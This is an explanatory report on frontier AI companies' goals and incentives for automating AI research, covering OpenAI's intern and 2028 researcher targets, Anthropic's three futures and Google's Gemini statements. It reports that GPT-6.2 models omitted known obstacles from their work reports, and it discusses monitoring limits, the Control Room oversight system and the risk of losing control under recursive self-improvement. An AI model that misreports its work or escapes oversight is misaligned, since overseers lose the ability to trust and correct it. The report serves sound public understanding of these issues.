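# Why frontier AI companies aim to automate AI research first: their stated goals and their incentives

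## What is automated AI research, and who is trying to build it?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set targets of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Sam Altman, its chief executive, first gave both dates in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems. The term covers everything from a programmer asking a chatbot for ten lines of code for an experiment to a model designing and training its own successor with no person involved. Staff at the leading AI companies use AI for small coding tasks every day, but neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic claims to have fully automated AI research. OpenAI's two targets fall between these extremes.

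OpenAI is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Many people inside these companies believe that automating their own research could have enormous consequences, but the idea is almost unknown in many other circles, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026) by Toner, Beers and colleagues. The report covers a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, held with people from AI companies, government and academia.

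### How a company makes a new model

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, and training means adjusting them. In the first stage, called pre-training, software adjusts the numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In later stages, called post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

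That account leaves out most of the work. Between one model and the next, staff try many improvements and put only some of them into the main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps: researchers design an improvement, write tests of the model's performance, build the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole cycle.

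All this work is usually called AI research and development, or AI R&D, though definitions differ slightly. Toner and colleagues count scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do, including work on better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security.

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its closest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore breaks the job into more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI has since used the same phases to sort its own researchers' use of AI. As a hypothetical example of the work, a team might want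 to find out whether stricter filtering of its training data would make the next model better at mathematics.

1. Decide what to work on and where to put the resources. The head of the team gives the filtering idea a share of the available computing power and turns down two other proposals.
2. Design the research idea and the engineering plan. A researcher specifies two small training runs, identical except that one uses the filtered data.
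3. Build the code and the datasets. An engineer writes the filter and produces the cleaned collection of text.
4. Run the training and the tests, and keep the hardware going. Someone watches both runs in progress and restarts one from a saved copy after a machine fails.
5. Analyse the results. The model trained on filtered data scores higher in mathematics but lower in history, and the researcher works out why.
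6. Communicate findings and decisions. The researcher writes a memo for the people who choose what goes into the next large model.

Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* said that hypotheses are quick to produce and implementation is slow, though both are crucial. A tool that only builds and runs experiments can therefore save many hours and still leave people to make the choices the result depends on. At the time of their workshop, Toner and colleagues found AI most useful in engineering, especially coding. But AI may also help choose which ideas to test. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases outperforming human experts.

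Epoch itself warns that a list of human tasks could mislead, because AI systems may not need to write each other memos and might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human research team's.

### From assistant to full recursive self-improvement

Epoch rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. The terms companies use describe whole systems rather than single tasks, and their meanings overlap.

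An AI assistant helps with a piece of work when someone asks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees used chatbots this way between 2023 and 2025. They asked for snippets of code, copied the output into a text editor, and did everything else themselves.

A coding agent writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, isolated the debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

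OpenAI uses the term "research intern" for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Anthropic tests each of its new models on a shorter task of this kind. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the task is well defined because people set both the goal and the measure of success in advance.

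An automated AI researcher would complete larger projects on its own. Anthropic published a small-scale approximation in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share their findings. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and much of the work in the "decide" phase has no such rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

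The most extreme form of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. In its full form, it needs no human work, not even to decide what the successor should be good at. OpenAI's goal for 2028 stops short of this, since the company describes a researcher that works under human supervision. But the term is used loosely, and OpenAI also counts what its current coding agents do as progress toward recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that it has not reached the full form and that reaching it is not inevitable, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

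Observers disagree about whether these are stages of a single process. Some see the present use of AI tools as the beginning of a loop in which AI improves AI. Others, Toner and colleagues report, see it as more like the switch from machine code to modern programming languages, which gave humans a better tool.

### Good's argument of 1965

The idea of the loop is much older than the companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician and contemporary of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably", he wrote, be an "intelligence explosion" that left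 human intelligence far behind. Good began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The companies' plan starts with a less capable machine than the one Good described. A system can speed up AI research without surpassing people at everything, as long as it is good at the six phases, or at enough of them to matter. Good's conclusion also requires each generation of machines to be better at design by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement, which his two steps do not establish. Otherwise, the gains shrink and progress levels off. The workshop participants disagreed about this, with some expecting compounding gains and others an early plateau.

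### Research compute and inference compute

AI model designers, human or machine, also need computers to test their designs. A company's research compute is the computing power it uses to run experiments and train new models, and its inference compute is the computing power it uses to run finished models for customers or its own staff.

Running experiments and answering customers' questions (inference) both use the same stock of specialised chips. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told prospective investors in November 2026 that the company trains and serves Claude on all four major families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to a transcript published by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In principle, a chip used for inference can run experiments at other times. Some chips suit one job better than the other, since inference depends heavily on memory and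 on the links between chips as well as on raw arithmetic, and Brown said that each type of chip needs its own costly software. But a company can often do more of one job by doing less of the other.

Buying more chips makes the choice easier but doesn't remove it. *Our latest work* (2026), Epoch AI's running list of its findings, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

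Automation complicates the division because research agents are finished models, and running them takes inference compute. The more work a company hands to agents, the more inference compute its research needs on top of research compute. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices the company charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

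Research can also help a company get more out of the chips it has. Anthropic calls a discovery that does this a compute multiplier, and calculates its effective compute as its physical capacity times all the multipliers it has found. With a multiplier of 4, a model that once took 100 units of computing to train takes 25. The company can use the other 75 for something else, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

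### The companies and their two incentives

Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies aim to automate AI R&D, and they cite the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta and xAI also train large models of their own. The five earn their money in different ways:

- OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses and developers for the use of its models.
- Anthropic sells access to Claude, as a chatbot and as a service that developers build into their own software, as Sacra's *Anthropic* describes. Businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue by an unaudited figure in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.
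- Google, the owner of Google DeepMind, earns most of its money from advertising and also sells cloud computing.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lives almost entirely on advertising.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sells subscriptions to its chatbot Grok and access to its models.

Google and Meta can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have to get the money from investors or from customers, whose every request uses inference compute. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to Sacra, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Epoch estimates that computing and infrastructure costs were equivalent to more than half of that revenue.

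Frontier AI companies have two incentives. The first is a research lead that may grow over time, because a company with better automated researchers could build better models sooner, including even better automated researchers. The second is revenue from outside customers, which pays for chips, although serving those customers also uses many of them. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, mentioned both when the company raised $65 billion in 2026. He said the money would help Anthropic serve customer demand and stay at the research frontier, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

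The incentives to sell AI and to automate research often favour the same purchases and products. A company can sell a coding agent and also give it to its own researchers, so building one does not show which purpose came first. The incentives conflict when chips are scarce and an experiment would use those needed to serve paying customers. They can also conflict when a new model is ready. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company that sees research automation as its main advantage may keep its best model to itself for longer, which means forgoing revenue from selling it.

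## What has OpenAI promised, and did it meet its first deadline?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its first target, an automated research intern. This is probably true by OpenAI's own definition, but that definition is easy to satisfy, and OpenAI took the measurements itself. The target for March 2028 is harder to judge because the company's leaders have described it in several different ways.

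### The announcement of October 2025

Altman presented the two dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025 with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program". In a written summary of the livestream, he described the dates as internal goals and said OpenAI "may totally fail". He wrote that the company was publishing them anyway because the effects could be so large that the public had an interest in knowing.

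So OpenAI never strictly promised either system. It published two internal targets and said that it might miss them.

According to the summary, the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. That many chips could run a very large number of copies at once, so the goal was closer to a workforce of interns than a single assistant.

Pachocki said the 2028 system would carry out larger research projects on its own. He added that this "AI researcher" was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

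News reports made the 2028 goal sound more definite than Altman's own words did. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, and Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, both added "fully automated" before Altman's phrase. Harvey took it to mean doing original scientific research from start to finish. Altman himself said "legitimate" in the livestream and "true" in the summary, and neither word specifies how much human help the system could have.

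The announcement also came at a useful time for the business. Bellan notes that on the same day, OpenAI finished becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which gave it new ways to raise capital. A company that needs a lot of money for computing has a reason to describe a large payoff. But the goal wasn't new. The Information commented at the time that an automated AI researcher had long been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

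### The 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher

OpenAI had set itself a related goal two years earlier. In July 2023 it formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and the team studied how to do this for systems much smarter than people.

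The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to run its work at scale. It would first develop a training method in which AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems, then check the resulting model for bad behaviour, and finally test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The automated researcher was meant to help solve those problems, so it would have had to arrive well before the July 2027 deadline.

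The team lasted less than a year. In December 2023 it published an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic gave to its Claude agents in 2026. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. When he left, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

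OpenAI still uses the argument behind its 2023 plan. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI will need AI systems working alongside its staff to make enough progress on alignment. The present goal is broader, covering AI research in general, with alignment as one use. It also has stronger support inside the company, since the chief executive and the chief scientist both describe it as a top priority. But the chief scientist at the time led the Superalignment team, and OpenAI still dropped the team long before its deadline.

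### How the 2028 goal has changed

In March 2026 Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that the automated researcher was OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. It would combine the company's work on reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer), agents, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. For 2028, the article described a system of many agents, and Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

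Altman and Pachocki gave a more modest description three months later, in June. They wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems in tandem with its own researchers, and that they did not want a future in which everything is automated. A company where agents do a third of the research alongside human staff would fit this description, but it would not be a research lab in a data center.

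By June the automated researcher was also one of three company goals. Pachocki calls them "north stars" in his essay of September 2026, *An Alien Mind*:

1. Build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement loop.
2. Deliver the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible.
3. Give everyone a personal AGI, meaning an AI system of roughly human generality for individual use.

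Pachocki considers the first goal by far the most urgent, and he believes that OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by focusing on self-improvement. On the day he published the essay, OpenAI repeated its March 2028 target and reported "strong progress" towards it.

OpenAI kept the same date in all of these statements, but the system it expects by then ranges from one that completes projects on its own to one that shares the work with people.

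### What OpenAI measured in September 2026

OpenAI based its claim about the intern on data from its own research organisation. It counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most, but not all, of their use of coding agents.

The most widely reported figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up how long the agents ran, converted the total into eight-hour days, and compared it with the number of days its staff worked. The ratio was still below 1 before June 2026, so it rose to 3.1 in a few months.

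eWeek points out that this may sound like three extra researchers for each person. But it is a measure of running time. One agent that runs around the clock completes three eight-hour workdays in a single day, so OpenAI would get a ratio of about 3 if every researcher simply kept one agent going day and night. An hour in which an agent finds a serious bug counts the same as an hour it spends on an approach that fails.

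Spending has the same limitation. The median researcher's $600 a day and the 90th percentile's $7,000 are the list price of the text their agents read and write, so both figures would change if OpenAI changed its prices. OpenAI charged developers 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A researcher whose agents processed the same amount of text with the newer model would go from $600 a day to about $480.

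The spending figures are better evidence of how quickly habits changed. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of agents. Use is also uneven, since a researcher at the 90th percentile spends roughly twelve times as much as the median researcher.

OpenAI also tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter. It was higher in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer. The number rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power alone would let people run more experiments, so the count doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

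OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for technical help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for such questions, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their troubleshooting office hours, and one stopped holding them. This is fairly direct evidence that agents have replaced some human work, although fixing broken experiments is only one part of research.

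OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the six phases in Epoch's list. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, so the shares probably understate planning somewhat. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But the count agrees with OpenAI's description of the work, in which people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

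The measurement closest to the definition of the intern is the agents' success rate on tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention, and the agents needed more steering on more complex tasks.

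The 4 to 8 hours are an estimate of human working time, and the agent may have needed much more or much less. A one-line correction also counts the same in this figure as a complete change of approach. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This could make the agents look better than they are, because it is much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis reached the right conclusion.

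### Did OpenAI meet its target?

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. This is correct, but OpenAI did not make the goal easier at the last moment. In March, more than five months before OpenAI claimed success, Heaven had already reported that the intern would take on tasks of a few days.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI never set a success rate, a limit on human interventions or a list of tasks. Its definition covers clearly specified tasks that a system does under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. A system that finished most one-hour tasks and an occasional three-day task would qualify. The frequent interventions don't count against OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction and human interns also need a lot of help.

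OpenAI's evidence is also weakest for the hardest part of the definition, tasks that take a few days. The only intervention rate it states is for tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. A task of a few days is at least twice as long and gives an agent more chances to go wrong. OpenAI did not report whether its intern runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the scale Altman gave in 2025.

OpenAI probably met its target as worded. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with a group of Claude agents also suggests that such a system was feasible. In a more convincing test, OpenAI would choose a set of multi-day tasks in advance, and outside researchers would grade the results and count the interventions.

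Even a clear success on such a test would not show how much faster OpenAI's models improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of the researchers' time. Suppose a ten-day project involves five days of coding and five days of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half days.

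### GPT-6.2 Astra and the "High" threshold

OpenAI has a separate scale for how much its models contribute to AI research, with two levels, High and Critical. The scale is part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, its safety report on two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

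In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

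The High threshold is therefore similar to the intern target but not identical. A mid-career engineer is more skilled than an intern, but engineering is only part of research. The system card lists five tests for self-improvement:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model receives the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program that has to perform a calculation faster than an existing version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
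- In NanoGPT, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has a fixed budget of time and computing power to make a trained model better at a particular task.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

In each of these tests, OpenAI supplies the goal and a way to measure success. A high score is good evidence that a model can build, run and debug experiments, but little evidence about whether it could choose a worthwhile question. Mowshowitz singles out the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. He thinks the tests are too narrow by themselves, but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff learn from using the model every day.

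OpenAI graded itself here as well, but the High rating meant extra work. Infobae reports that before expanding the use of Astra inside the company, OpenAI examined the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI could have avoided this work by rating the model lower, and Mowshowitz gives it credit for admitting the result. But a High rating also helps advertise a model that OpenAI sells to programmers, so the admission was partly in the company's interest.

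### What an automated researcher would need by March 2028

When OpenAI made its September announcement, the second deadline was about eighteen months away. To complete larger research projects on its own, an AI system would have to improve on the intern in several ways.

It would need to work for longer with less help. OpenAI has not said how large a "larger research project" is, but it has to take longer than the intern's tasks, which last a few days. At present, a person still steps in during most of the successful attempts at tasks of up to one working day. Small errors also add up over a long project. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting through each day's work without a serious mistake, and the days were independent, it would have about a 12% chance of getting through twenty days without one.

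It would also need better judgement, because even if humans choose the overall subject, a project of several months includes many smaller decisions about which result to trust and when to give up on an idea. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. Checking whether a program runs faster takes minutes, but the value of a research direction may only become clear after months. If Pachocki is right, the planning that agents rarely do today may be slow to improve.

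People would have to be able to trust the system's reports, because someone who supervises a long project can't check every step. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

OpenAI checks for such problems mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, but Pachocki writes that the company can rely on this less and less. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A system could therefore be capable of doing the research by 2028, but OpenAI might still not trust it to work alone.

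Finally, the system would need enough computing power for its experiments. OpenAI writes that computing power already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. An automated researcher that comes up with ideas faster than people do would worsen this shortage.

How much of this OpenAI needs by March 2028 depends on which description of the goal it uses. Agents' running time already makes up about three quarters of the combined hours of agents and staff, so OpenAI could argue today that AI systems do "a significant fraction" of its research, as Altman and Pachocki put it in June. The goal Pachocki described in October 2025 is much harder to claim early, because it requires a system that has completed a large research project on its own. OpenAI's September 2026 progress report gave no example of such a system.

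## What have the other developers said they are aiming for?

OpenAI's two dated targets are unusual. The closest equivalent from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or Microsoft is Elon Musk's prediction that xAI will fully automate the making of its models no later than 2027. Google's leaders mostly describe what their models already do, and Anthropic describes a trend and warns about where it could lead.

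These are different types of statement. A goal is what a company says it is trying to achieve. A forecast is what it expects to happen, whether or not it wants it to. A report of present practice describes how its staff already work, and a warning describes a danger. A company that says its models help build its next models is reporting present practice, even if the claim may sound like a goal.

Some companies use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) strictly, while others use it so loosely that any feedback from an AI system counts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article from September 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Every large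 developer already does this. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used the term in its strict sense, and Anthropic, Google and xAI all say they have not yet achieved RSI in that sense.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic set out its position in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Anthropic uses the strict definition of self-improvement and writes that self-improvement in this sense is "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

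The essay's timeline of how Anthropic develops its models ends with "Closing the loop", an entry dated "20XX?" about agents that build and train models themselves.

Anthropic then describes three possible futures:

1. Progress stalls, and today's AI spreads through the economy.
2. AI does much of the work of developing AI, while people still set the research directions and judge the results.
3. AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement and start to build their own successors.

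Progress could stall if the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one doesn't come from more data and computing power. Developers would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. Progress could also stall if chips, electricity or the connections between chips ran short, or if an outside shock suddenly cut the supply. Anthropic expects major changes even if its models never improve again. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and fixing them became a bigger problem than finding them.

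Anthropic includes the stall "for completeness" but doesn't think it is likely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. This is weak evidence, since growth that eventually levels off can look exponential until shortly before it slows. A company headed for a stall could have seen the same data in June 2026.

Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a future in which AI development is substantially automated but people stay in charge. An organisation of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic doesn't think Claude needs good research judgement for this to happen. New ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If Claude does that work and people spend their time choosing directions, each person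 can direct far more research.

As at OpenAI, the work that is hardest to automate would limit the overall pace, an effect known as Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Staff who work with Claude also come up with many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic presents this second future as a forecast, but it is very similar to the modest version of OpenAI's 2028 goal that Altman and Pachocki gave in the same month.

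With full recursive self-improvement, the pace of AI development would depend on computing power and on how quickly AI systems found ways to use it more efficiently. People would mostly oversee and check the work of a growing "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. The models might find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could get worse with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic expects some progress outside the laboratory to be slower, since even a very intelligent system can't find out in a week what a drug does over decades of use.

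### Has Anthropic set a date or called this a goal?

Anthropic does neither in the essay. It gives dates only for narrower achievements. It expected Claude's code to be better than its engineers' code within the year, and it wrote that if the present trend continues, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. A system could reach both milestones and still depend on people to decide what to research.

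In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. The Los Angeles Times noted that Anthropic still had not said explicitly how close it was to fully autonomous improvement.

But the trend is partly the result of Anthropic's own decisions. The essay's subtitle refers to "our progress toward recursive self-improvement", and people usually talk about progress toward something they are trying to reach. Anthropic also writes that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". It could decide differently, and it acknowledges this when it writes that the future depends both on whether the trend continues and on "what we choose to do if it does".

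Chan and colleagues claim that companies like Anthropic aim to automate AI research. This is compatible with the essay if the aim is the second future. Anthropic is clearly working to automate more of its research, and it reports the results as progress. It does not say it wants to achieve full recursive self-improvement by any date, and it writes that a slower pace would probably be good if other developers slowed down too.

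### Google's goal for coding agents

The clearest statement of a goal at Google comes from co-founder Sergey Brin, who told Google DeepMind staff in a memo that they had to improve their agents quickly and make Google's models the main developers of code. He wrote that this was necessary to win the final stage of the AI race, according to an Indonesian news report, *Sergey Brin Kembali Pegang Kendali AI Google, Dorong Gemini Bisa Kembangkan Diri* (2026), which cites an August article in The Street. Brin also hopes that better coding agents will lead to systems that help create the next generation of AI.

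The memo doesn't set a target like OpenAI's, because writing code is only part of AI research and the quoted passage has no deadline beyond "quickly". Brin also has no executive post at Google's parent company, Alphabet, although he spends much of his time with DeepMind's researchers and informally helps direct their work on Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Brin returned to the subject in a video that Google published on 14 October 2026, a round-table discussion about how it made Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model. He compared what was happening to stepping onto a treadmill of recursive self-improvement, as IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声* reports in Chinese. He said that researchers and models were now building the next version together, and cited Google's recent Flash models, a lighter line released before Argon, as evidence. He added that the company would already be several models further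 on by the time people saw the video, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026).

These remarks describe current practice, and they use "self-improvement" loosely, since researchers are still involved. They do show that Google is pursuing self-improvement deliberately. It has put Vihan Jain in charge of this work for Gemini, and 凤凰网 reports that Brin has used his influence to make it a higher priority.

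Jain gave a more specific example in a post on X. He wrote that the self-improvement loop has sped up when a post-training team stops asking for raw chips and asks for an Argon quota instead. These teams have traditionally needed chips to run their own experiments. A team that would rather have more use of a finished model must expect Argon to do some of the work that people did before. It is also asking for inference compute instead of research compute.

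### Google's own measurements of Argon

In its safety report on Argon, Google was much more cautious than Brin. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of AI speeding up AI research as low for now. A Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), compares these findings with Brin's remarks.

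"End-to-end" means from the first idea to the finished improvement. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people reviewed every change before release, and about 88% of changes still needed human editing. Staff handed 11.9% of code contributions entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. Argon solved only about half of the tasks on an internal DeepMind test.

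Google also checked whether its models were improving faster than before. It combined 92 tests into a single index of Gemini's abilities. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points per month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

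The judgement that research had not sped up rests on a survey of just 12 senior managers and specialists. They could have overestimated or underestimated any speed-up, and a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low risk rating. Still, the index also shows no clear acceleration.

Brin's remarks and the safety report don't necessarily conflict, because models can help with many parts of the work without making the whole process noticeably faster, especially if people still have to check each change. But Google had not entered a rapid loop of self-improvement, at least by its own measurements of Argon, though Brin's remarks could be read that way.

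### Pichai's forecast and Kavukcuoglu's claim

In *Sundar Pichai*, an interview from the same month, Kantrowitz asked Google's chief executive whether there was reason to worry about accelerating towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Pichai replied that it was a continuum and that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". He said Google has self-improvement loops in various parts of model development, with agents helping its researchers in a partly automated way. He expected further progress along the continuum in the following year.

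Asked why Google couldn't manage with models that were merely good enough for its products, Pichai answered that frontier models will be better at developing the next set of models. He said Google had seen "a steep point of inflection" when it gave Argon to its own developers. So he counts research automation as one benefit of having the best model, along with seeing new capabilities earlier and serving cloud customers who want the strongest model available.

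On Alphabet's earnings call on 28 October, Pichai said he expected "continued acceleration because of RSI" (recursive self-improvement) over the next twelve months, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* also reports that he expected further acceleration over that period, but doesn't mention self-improvement as the cause.

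The word "continued" is hard to reconcile with the Argon report, published the same month, in which Google found no significant acceleration of AI research. Pichai may have meant something else, such as how fast Google's engineers write software. He told investors that Argon had been a major inflection point for coding inside the company, and Free Press Journal reports that teams working on Chrome, advertising and Search used it to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. Their gains show that Argon is a useful coding agent, but because those teams make Google's products, the gains aren't evidence that research on the next Gemini has become faster.

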